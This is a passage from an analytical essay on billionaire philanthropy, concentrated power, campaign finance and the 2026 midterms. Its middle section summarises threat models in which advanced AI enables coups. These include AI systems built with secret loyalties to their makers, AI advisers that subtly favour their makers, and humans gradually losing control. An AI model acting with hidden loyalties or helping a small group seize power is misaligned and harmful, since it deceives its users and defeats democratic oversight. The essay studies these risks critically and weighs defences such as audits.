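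Alexander replies that the government would not spend the money on the same causes. He also does not accept that Congress represents the public better, since polls at the time gave it 19% approval and Gates 76%. But those polls don't address Reich's point, because people can like a donor and still have no way to remove him. Alexander's point about where the money would go is much stronger. Congolese children have no vote in the United States, and taxing Moskovitz more would probably buy them few nets. A critic could still ask for a larger public aid budget, or for Congolese officials to have more say over the grant. GiveWell has given them a little say by making $54 million of the grant conditional on Congo's malaria program and other partners agreeing.

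### Whether hostility discourages giving

For years Alexander had heard people criticize Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to schools in Newark, but he learned that Zuckerberg had bought a $59 million estate at Lake Tahoe only when he looked for examples of Zuckerberg's extravagance. If billionaires get bad publicity for charity and none for mansions and yachts, he argues, they will buy more mansions and yachts. He says critics might win Amazon's warehouse workers another $4 an hour, but ten million people could die if Bezos also saw how people treat Gates and decided that charity wasn't worth the abuse.

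Alexander sorted 25 popular tweets about the Newark gift and found 19 negative ones, compared with 6 of 25 about Gates and malaria. The sample is tiny, and it doesn't measure how criticism affects giving. He names no billionaire who gave less because of criticism. *Response To (SlateStarCodex): Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* agrees that criticizing gifts leads to fewer of them, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate.

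Public disapproval may push some rich people to give. Wooldridge (2026) writes in *America's Plutocrats Are Derailing Democracy* that Americans have not reviled billionaires so much since the Gilded Age, yet Anthropic's founders have made very large pledges in the same period. In the Gilded Age, Andrew Carnegie wrote that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced", and he gave away about $350 million, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

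Alexander could answer that Carnegie thought it disgraceful to keep a fortune, whereas many modern critics attack giving it away. Those attacks might matter because, as Singer says in The Nation's *Back Talk*, people give when they believe others are giving. Coverage that treated every gift as a trick could make generosity look rarer than it is.

Criticism can also improve gifts. Alexander agrees that people should push donors to think harder before they give to rich universities and concert halls. That leaves a sensible but narrower rule that critics should judge a gift by its effects and not treat giving as suspicious in itself. The rule still allows criticism of a donor's company or lobbying.

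### Private fortunes as a check on the state

Tuna and Moskovitz have also paid to get people out of jail. One charity they support, the Bronx Freedom Fund, found that 92% of suspects who got no help with bail pleaded guilty, while more than half of those who got help and reached trial would have all charges dropped. The government was spending about $100 billion a year on prisons and policing the people in them. Alexander doubts that it would have used the couple's money to undo its mistakes.

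He has several such cases. After President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for stem cell research in 2001, the insurance billionaire Eli Broad gave $25 million to the field. The heiress Katharine McCormick financed the research behind the contraceptive pill. The foundation of the hedge fund billionaire Robert Mercer paid for most of a trial of the drug MDMA as a treatment for trauma, which no government agency would fund. If all money went through one organization, Alexander argues, one bad decision at the top could end a whole line of work. (The MDMA treatment later met a public check. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve it.)

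Alexander is not worried that donors will become too powerful, because the federal budget was 400 times as large as billionaire philanthropy. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism* gives almost the same ratio for 2024, with a budget of nearly $7 trillion and $16 billion in donations from the top 50 donors. But Alexander's own examples suggest that small sums can direct large ones. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, sponsored a California ballot initiative that directed state money to stem cell research, and Tuna and Moskovitz funded another that banned the smallest cages on the state's farms. Voters approved both, which counts in their favor, but an ordinary citizen with an equally good idea could not have paid for the campaign.

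Private money also pays for things that Alexander's readers would hate. The Mercer family, which funded research on MDMA, also backed the right-wing site Breitbart News and Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Alexander says that charity resembles investing, where one enormous success makes up for a hundred duds. An investor can lose no more than he put in, so the comparison works for gifts that merely fail, but a political donation can do harm far beyond its size.

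In *The Rich Are Not Like You and Me*, published in Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell raises the more basic difficulty that a private fortune checks the state only if its owner is willing to oppose the state. He sees technology owners and the Trump administration trading favors instead. He adds that rivals, markets and public opposition restrain these owners less than social scientists once assumed. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Billionaire Derangement or Elective Affinity* (2026) goes further and accuses Elon Musk of using his government post to shut down investigations of his own businesses.

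In *America Isn't an Oligarchy*, his essay on "billionaire derangement syndrome", Cowen denies that billionaires control the state. State and local governments spend most of their money on schools, roads and Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. The federal government spends most of its budget on pensions, health care, defense and interest on its debt. Voters want most of these things, Cowen says, and billionaires neither created the programs nor keep them going. An article on Conservative Article Annals (2026) adds that New York and California, home to 38% of American billionaires, have two of the country's highest top income tax rates, and that New York City elected a socialist mayor.

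This is good evidence that billionaires don't decide everything, but weaker evidence about the few matters they care about most. Budgets show what governments buy, while the very rich may care more about what they pay in tax. Krugman cites a paper by Balkir and colleagues that puts the average tax rate of the 400 richest Americans at 24%, against 30% for the whole population and 45% for people with high earnings from work. High state income taxes also do little to reduce a fortune held in unsold shares. Cowen could reply that a low rate does not prove that billionaires arranged it, and budgets and tax tables alone cannot settle whether they did.

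### What generosity shows about other powers

Defenders take the 80% giving pledge by Anthropic's co-founders as a sign of good motives, though Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable. Their interest in charity at least seems to have begun long before they were wealthy. The Associated Press reports that Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car.

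Skeptics suspect that donors deceive themselves or the public. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, argues that people who judge actions by their total benefit easily convince themselves that whatever suits them, even flying by private jet, is for the general good. According to an essay quoted by Leiter Reports (2022), Bezos announced his philanthropy on television minutes before news broke that Amazon would lay off thousands of workers. Singer argues, in a passage from Political Automaton's *Peter Singer's ethics of charity* (2008), that motives matter less than whether the rich have an obligation to give. That is a good defense of the gift, but it gives up the claim about donors' character. Alexander's argument about incentives also weakens that claim, because donors who would stop giving if the praise stopped are giving partly for the praise.

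Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the most prominent donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. He is now serving 25 years for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Any lives his donations saved still count, but people who took his generosity as evidence that he would treat his customers' deposits honestly made a costly mistake. Liberal Currents' *Billionaires Are Hoarding Power, Not Money* argues more generally that the possibility of abuse is a danger even if most billionaires behave well.

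Defenders can still claim the limited kind of trust that Hardin described, in which people trust a particular person to do a particular thing. GiveWell publishes its reasoning, pays outsiders to check it and lists the ways it could be wrong, so people have good grounds to trust Tuna and Moskovitz to fund malaria nets well. That doesn't give people grounds to trust the couple's influence on elections or AI policy, where no comparable record exists. Similarly, even if Anthropic's founders gave away every share they have promised, the public would know little more about how they would use their 50.1% of the vote in a dispute over the company's future.

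## The argument that advanced AI makes concentrated power a catastrophic risk

Rulers and owners have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Strikers and civil servants who resign exploit the same dependence. According to the third position, advanced AI could end this dependence, because a president with AI soldiers and officials, or an owner with an AI workforce, could act without human cooperation.

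If that is right, it undercuts a common reply to the case for structural distrust, which is that courts, elections and competitors still restrain the powerful. Those checks depend on the people who operate them. A court can rule against a government, but the ruling has force only while officials and police are willing to act on it.

### From automation to a seizure of power

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, begins its argument with labor. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million today. Anyone in charge of that many people has to persuade them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. If AI could do most of the work, a small group could run an equally large project without having to persuade so many people, and income would shift from workers to the owners of the machines.

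The next stage is unequal access. Labs already use some models they have not released. Once AI can do AI research, the first lab to automate it might improve its models so quickly that rivals never catch up.

A group with such a lead could turn it into political power in three ways, each of which makes the others easier. It could use AI to take over a government or another institution. It could become so rich that institutions no longer constrained it. Or it could keep opponents from understanding what was happening, through secrecy, mass persuasion or AI advisers that subtly favor their makers.

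Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the first route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law.
- The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve whoever bought them but side with their makers when it mattered.
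- A few people in a company or government could keep for themselves systems far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use them to gain power step by step.

The first danger comes mainly from governments and the second mainly from companies, so a remedy for one can make the other worse. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of the labs would make a coup by executives harder but might make one by officials easier. Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures against both, such as auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several independent parties access to the best models, and buying critical government systems from more than one supplier.

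Replacing soldiers is the most doubtful step in the argument. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and this kind would need a military that had already given autonomous systems control of a great deal of force without adequate safeguards. 80,000 Hours concedes that the scenarios may sound far-fetched but thinks great-power rivalry could rush armies into handing over that control. It adds that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, because they persuaded other forces not to intervene. Those cases only partly support the argument, since the plotters still needed the other units to stand aside.

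The timing is also very uncertain. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave even odds that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about all human occupations, they gave even odds by 2116. The answers differ by nearly 70 years even though the questions are similar, so they are weak evidence of when any of this could happen.

Such a concentration of power would be catastrophic mainly because people might never be able to reverse it. Dictators' need for human cooperation has never reliably protected people. The Khmer Rouge found enough helpers to kill about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and fell only when Vietnam invaded. But a regime that used AI in place of its people's work could ignore strikes, and one that had outgrown every other country would not have to fear invasion. AI systems might also go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after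 the ruler's death.

### Losing influence without a coup

Power could also become concentrated gradually, without anyone seizing it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, whose executives sit on a government council that oversees all American AI development. Apex's systems draft the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter the information that other members see. By 2035 the executives could take over openly, but they don't need to because they already shape the council's decisions.

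*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that does not need an Apex. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy that could do without people.

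Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee to earn a living, and customers can buy it because they earn a living too. Wages and other payments for labor have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, most households would lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces.

A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or represented than one funded by taxes on their work. Competition would push everyone to leave more decisions to AI, since a company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that did not. The companies that gained most could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would weaken the public's remaining means of resisting.

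Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people make a shrinking share of economic decisions but may live well on dividends or government payments, so the loss could be hard to notice amid rapid growth. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

Founders and shareholders might lose influence along with everyone else, because a good deal of power could pass to AI systems that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Distrust of billionaires would then be misdirected, since even a founder of excellent character, or whoever replaced him, would face the same pressure to hand over decisions.

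*Gradual Disempowerment* describes mechanisms but does not measure their strength. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Oil offers a rough historical comparison. Several Persian Gulf governments are funded mainly by oil instead of taxes on work and allow their citizens little say, as the theory would predict. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state no longer depends on taxing its people's labor. The comparison is limited, though, because Norway still needs Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and teachers.

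Voters could also tax AI profits and share out the proceeds while they still had enough influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would act in time, partly because they expect companies to use their wealth to influence policy. The strength of that reason depends on how strong the evidence is that money buys political outcomes.

### Lab leaders who share the fear

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors he most fears could use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies like his own. He says these companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could use their products to "brainwash" millions of customers. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone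 army without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei also thinks democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population, and he worries that the leverage this gives people is already starting to weaken. He compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, which was about 2% of the American economy, or roughly $600 billion in today's economy. Elon Musk's $900 billion is about 3%. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei said on a podcast in February that power had concentrated in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident".

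*Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman named concentrated power and losing control of the technology as the two main dangers that could derail AI. He has also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

Amodei had to defend himself on the same subject in November, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought superintelligent AI should eventually take over some human decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, and said AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from start to finish. Kulveit and colleagues would find little reassurance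 in that distinction, because in their account people lose control by handing over one sensible task after another.

Warning about a technology is in tension with racing to build it, a point the journalist Garrison Lovely presses in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He argues that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with the labs' effort to replace people with machines, which nobody voted for.

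Amodei answered a similar objection in his January essay. He wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wants to deny those countries advanced chips and use the time gained to build more carefully.

That answer is partly convincing, but it raises the same doubt about Anthropic that Scott Alexander raised about Jeff Bezos and Amazon. If rivals would have produced Claude's equivalent almost as quickly, Anthropic deserves less blame for AI's dangers and less credit for its benefits. Its contribution would then be whatever it does differently from those rivals.

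On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards, and OpenAI said it had taken a similar step, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. In January, Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing the technology untenable. Six weeks is a short delay, but the two announcements suggest that leading rivals can at least slow down together.

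The delay makes models safer but doesn't change who controls them. Amodei's proposal to give independent auditors "employee-like access" to the labs is more relevant to concentrated power, because they might notice a secret loyalty or a misuse of computing power. In his January essay he also wrote that people who lead the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Anthropic's co-founders have pledged most of their wealth but kept their controlling vote.

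Some people suspect that such warnings are marketing. Amodei denies this and says they are not in the company's commercial interest. He has also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year after it began to oppose government policy on AI, so speaking out does not seem to have hurt the company financially. Whether the argument about lost cooperation is right does not depend on his motives.

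### How concentrated the industry is now

A single lab would need a large and lasting lead in computing power, money or technology to dominate the rest of society. On current measures, a few companies are far ahead of everyone else, but none has a large lead over the rest of that group.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that private companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in early 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and companies have built a great deal since. It is better evidence that public institutions are falling behind industry than that one company is ahead of the others.

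OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), while expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. That revenue is still less than 0.1% of world output. Amodei imagines a future in which AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps firms that build on AI bring in about $3 trillion a year.

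The leading labs have only a short technical lead. In mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second, just behind Anthropic's, and the best models that anyone can download, which are Chinese, are some months behind. But public rankings leave out models the labs haven't released. Castro describes Axios reporting that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether some of their internal models can safely be released at all. If a lab withheld its best model for good safety reasons, only that lab could use it.

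A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but hardly at all if rivals could keep pace.

### What the experts' estimates mean

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

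For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
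|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of the first four means little, because only 0.02 points separate them. As the last column shows, the experts thought sensible measures would cut the danger from competition by more than half but the danger from centralized power by only about two-fifths. One explained that the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so the process reinforces itself. However, the researchers deliberately left the measures vague, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

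The 18% estimate covers more than AI-enabled coups. The study defined power centralization broadly, as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. It counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused intangible damage on a civilizational scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who expected AI monopolies to cost consumers $100 billion could therefore give a high probability without expecting anyone to seize a government. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

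The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. Some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Participants rated the severity only of risks in their own fields, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 depending on the risk. They were specialists in AI risk with no forecasting record, and such specialists tend to give extreme events much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

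Another question in the study avoids two of these problems, because the researchers asked all the experts, whatever their field, to pick the three risks that worried them most, without using the severity scale. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%, after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. This is decent evidence that people who study AI risk take concentrated power seriously, but the probabilities deserve much less weight.

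A smaller European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), also found concern about concentrated power. It surveyed policymakers, academics, think tanks and a few people from industry in mid-2024. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% named concentration of power, ahead of disinformation at 46%. But only about 22 people answered, so 55% is roughly 12 people. Several also said they worried more about near- and medium-term harm to society than about threats to humanity's existence. Their answers therefore support the general case for distrusting concentrated power better than they support the catastrophic version.

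### Slow institutions and the danger of spreading AI

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) give a reason to doubt the catastrophic version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and those on open-ended tasks.

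This is a strong reason to doubt a sudden takeover. Even after a better model appears, an army needs time to replace its soldiers, because it has to buy equipment, rewrite rules and train commanders, and legislators, journalists and rival officers can object at every stage. Governing a country is also an extremely open-ended task. Davidson and his co-authors could reply that a leader who wanted a loyal AI force would hurry its adoption, and that he would need to change only a few institutions, not the whole economy.

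Slow change is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which is already gradual. It gives people more time to respond, but each company and government would still face pressure to hand over more decisions to AI. Much therefore depends on how well institutions use the time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for reforming institutions and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

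Spreading AI more widely is another natural response to concentrated power, but it has its own dangers. Amodei fears that powerful models could give would-be mass killers the skills they now lack, especially in biology. Anthropic runs filters to block such help, and for some models these account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot force users to keep such filters. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single developer would be under less pressure to neglect safety and that fewer people could then misuse the technology. However, it thinks the race to become that developer might itself be dangerous.

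Competition among labs is a less drastic way to divide power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition is a reasonable defense against one lab dominating the rest, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account it also forces companies to take people out of decisions. The policy that makes a coup less likely could therefore speed up people's gradual loss of influence.

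80,000 Hours suggests that labs share their best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. This would prevent any one group from having a monopoly without giving everyone dangerous tools. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop.

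## Whether money buys political outcomes

Many people who say that the rich run American politics are thinking of *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It concluded that economic elites and business groups strongly influence national policy, while average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Critics have since shown that the data cannot support the claim about average citizens. The data also contain almost no information about billionaires, so evidence about very rich donors has to come from elsewhere.

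### Whose preferences predict policy

Gilens and his research assistants collected 1,779 poll questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, on whether Americans favored a specific change in federal policy. One proposal was to give the president a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a spending bill. For each proposal, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. His team checked whether the government made the change within four years and which powerful interest groups supported or opposed it.

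In Gilens and Page's data, average citizens' preferences predicted policy fairly well on their own. But average and affluent citizens often want the same things, so the researchers put both groups and interest groups into a single statistical model. The predicted chance that a policy change would be adopted was 18% if one in five affluent citizens favored it and 45% if four in five did. Moving interest groups from strong opposition to strong support raised the chance from 16% to 47%. The chance stayed near 30% however many average citizens favored the change.

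The "affluent" in this research were people at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. Two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn about that much together, as Enns (2026) points out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens and Page argued that the truly wealthy probably have even more influence. This is plausible, but they had no data to test it.

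Middle-income and affluent Americans also rarely disagree. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups were on the same side in 89.6% of them. Of the 185 disagreements, the affluent won 98 and the middle won 87, a split that could easily be due to chance. The affluent did have an edge in getting new policies adopted. When only one group had a majority in favor of a change, the government adopted it 37% of the time if that group was the affluent and 26% if it was the middle. Some of the affluent's wins were liberal, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

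Gilens accepts that ordinary people often get the policies they want. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), he describes them as "more or less coincident beneficiaries", who win because richer people happen to agree. Under Pettit's theory this would still be a serious problem, because someone who gets her way only while richer people agree has no control of her own. The objection therefore depends largely on whether average citizens' influence is close to zero.

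Enns shows that an earlier and much-cited test by Gilens could not have settled this. Gilens had looked only at proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. That seems a sensible way to find out who wins, but it can hide influence that exists. Suppose that support from the poor really does help a bill:

| Type of bill | Support among the poor | Chance of passing |
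|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more | 20% | 30% |
| The affluent like it more | 40% | 40% |
| The poor like it more | 60% | 25% |
| The poor like it more | 80% | 35% |

Within each type, 20 more points of support from the poor raise a bill's chance of passing by 10 points. But a trend line through all four rows is flat, so pooling them would suggest that the poor had no influence. This is Simpson's paradox, and Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data.

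The 2014 model avoided that problem by using all the proposals, but it can hardly separate the effects of middle-income and affluent support, which rise and fall almost in step (a correlation of 0.94). Enns found that the result depends heavily on a correction for errors in the polls, and nobody knows how large that correction should be. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, had already argued that the method greatly underestimates the influence of middle-income citizens. Gilens and Page replied that his simulated data did not match their real data. When Enns compared the public as a whole with organized interest groups, he found that policy responded to both by similar amounts.

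In a 2026 blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes. Enns had found that proposals pass more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do, which Gelman thought sounded close to the usual view that the rich have more say. Enns answered that the pattern also holds for proposals that most affluent people oppose, so somebody else may be pushing those through. They agree that influence probably rises steeply toward the very top of the income scale and that these polls cannot measure it.

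### What donors get from Congress

Comparing politicians' votes with their donors' wishes doesn't reliably measure influence, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoids this problem by using a randomized experiment.

In the summer of 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action wanted members of Congress to co-sponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 congressional districts, about a dozen CREDO Action members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting. The group then emailed the 191 House offices, all of the same party, to request the meetings. It told 64 offices, picked at random, that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and told the other 127 that they were "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same.

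| Most senior person offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but much more likely to get one with somebody important. The 12.5% and 2.4% in the second row represent eight offices and three, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The emails did not say that the visitors had given to the politician they wanted to meet, and someone who hands over a large check in person probably gets even better treatment. Staff may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was serious about the bill, in which case money would explain less of the result.

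The experiment could not show whether meetings change policy. The House never voted on the bill, and only nine members co-sponsored it during the study, in equal proportions from both sets of offices. Access still matters to people without money, because the time members of Congress spend with donors leaves less for everyone else.

Donors' advantage in access may not extend to all officials. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But the law requires cities to answer such requests, while members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

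### Whether campaigns change votes

A donor who wants different people in office has to influence voters, which is harder than getting a meeting. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In such experiments, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or in person, and researchers compare how they vote with how the voters left out do. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

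This weak result cannot be explained by rival campaigns cancelling each other out, a common explanation for such results, because the other side did not know which voters were in the experiment and could not aim its replies at them. Kalla and Broockman think that by the autumn most voters have heard the arguments and know which party they prefer. Contact many months earlier changed some minds, but the effect faded before election day.

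"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" estimates that campaign contact and advertising have an average persuasive effect of zero in general elections, but it finds real effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label. It has less evidence on television and online advertising than on mail and canvassing, and it does not cover how money affects who runs or what candidates promise. Campaigns can also raise turnout. The estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt that a donor can persuade a Democrat to vote Republican in October, but it does not show that money has no effect on elections.

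### Musk and the 2026 midterms

Elon Musk put about $445 million into the 2026 midterms, far more than anyone else, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026). Individuals may give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election, but they can give any amount to a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. About $216 million of Musk's money went to his own super PAC, America PAC. Much of the total supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas.

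Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico, and Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Another large donor, the financier Jeff Yass, gave $109 million in all. He was the main backer of Vivek Ramaswamy for governor of Ohio, and Ramaswamy lost by about seven points.

These defeats are what we would expect from Kalla and Broockman's experiments, but they do not prove that the money had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it. Musk could also afford to lose, since his $445 million was about 0.05% of his wealth, equivalent to $100 for a household worth $200,000. Robeyns's point that the very rich give up almost nothing when they spend on politics holds whether or not they win.

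The $445 million total published for 2026 already includes Musk's donations to America PAC, so adding that committee's own spending would count the same money twice. The final figure is probably higher, because the last official reports before the election ran only through October 14. Cameron, citing an analysis by the transparency group OpenSecrets, reports that the concentration extends well beyond Musk, with 100 people supplying 64% of the money that independent groups spent.

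### The AI industry's two networks

Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that would override state laws on AI (preemption). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a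 ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million of his own money. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has also given millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. Even without campaign advertising, paying to promote particular AI laws is political influence. Anthropic may sincerely want those laws and still benefit from them, since an established company can bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small rival can. Someone who objects to OpenAI's president funding one network should also object, on structural grounds, to Anthropic's chief executive funding the other.

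The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

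The side with nearly twice as much money therefore lost, in the kind of election where persuasion is supposed to work. Leading the Future defeated a candidate it opposed, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district may not elect a friendlier representative. Perhaps both campaigns changed some minds and roughly offset each other, or voters preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

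After that the industry grew cautious. It had put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of its direct spending went to closely contested races in the general election, according to Sledge. The largest amount in those races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then the money had probably had an effect donors didn't intend, making an AI company's support a liability for some candidates.

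### Two propositions in California

Rich donors did much better in California's ballot measures. Under Proposition 40, every Californian worth more than $1 billion would have paid the state 5% of that fortune, once, mostly to fund health care. The measure's sponsor, a health care workers' union, estimated that it would raise $100 billion. Opponents spent $378 million, outspending supporters by more than 10 to 1, and the measure failed by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*).

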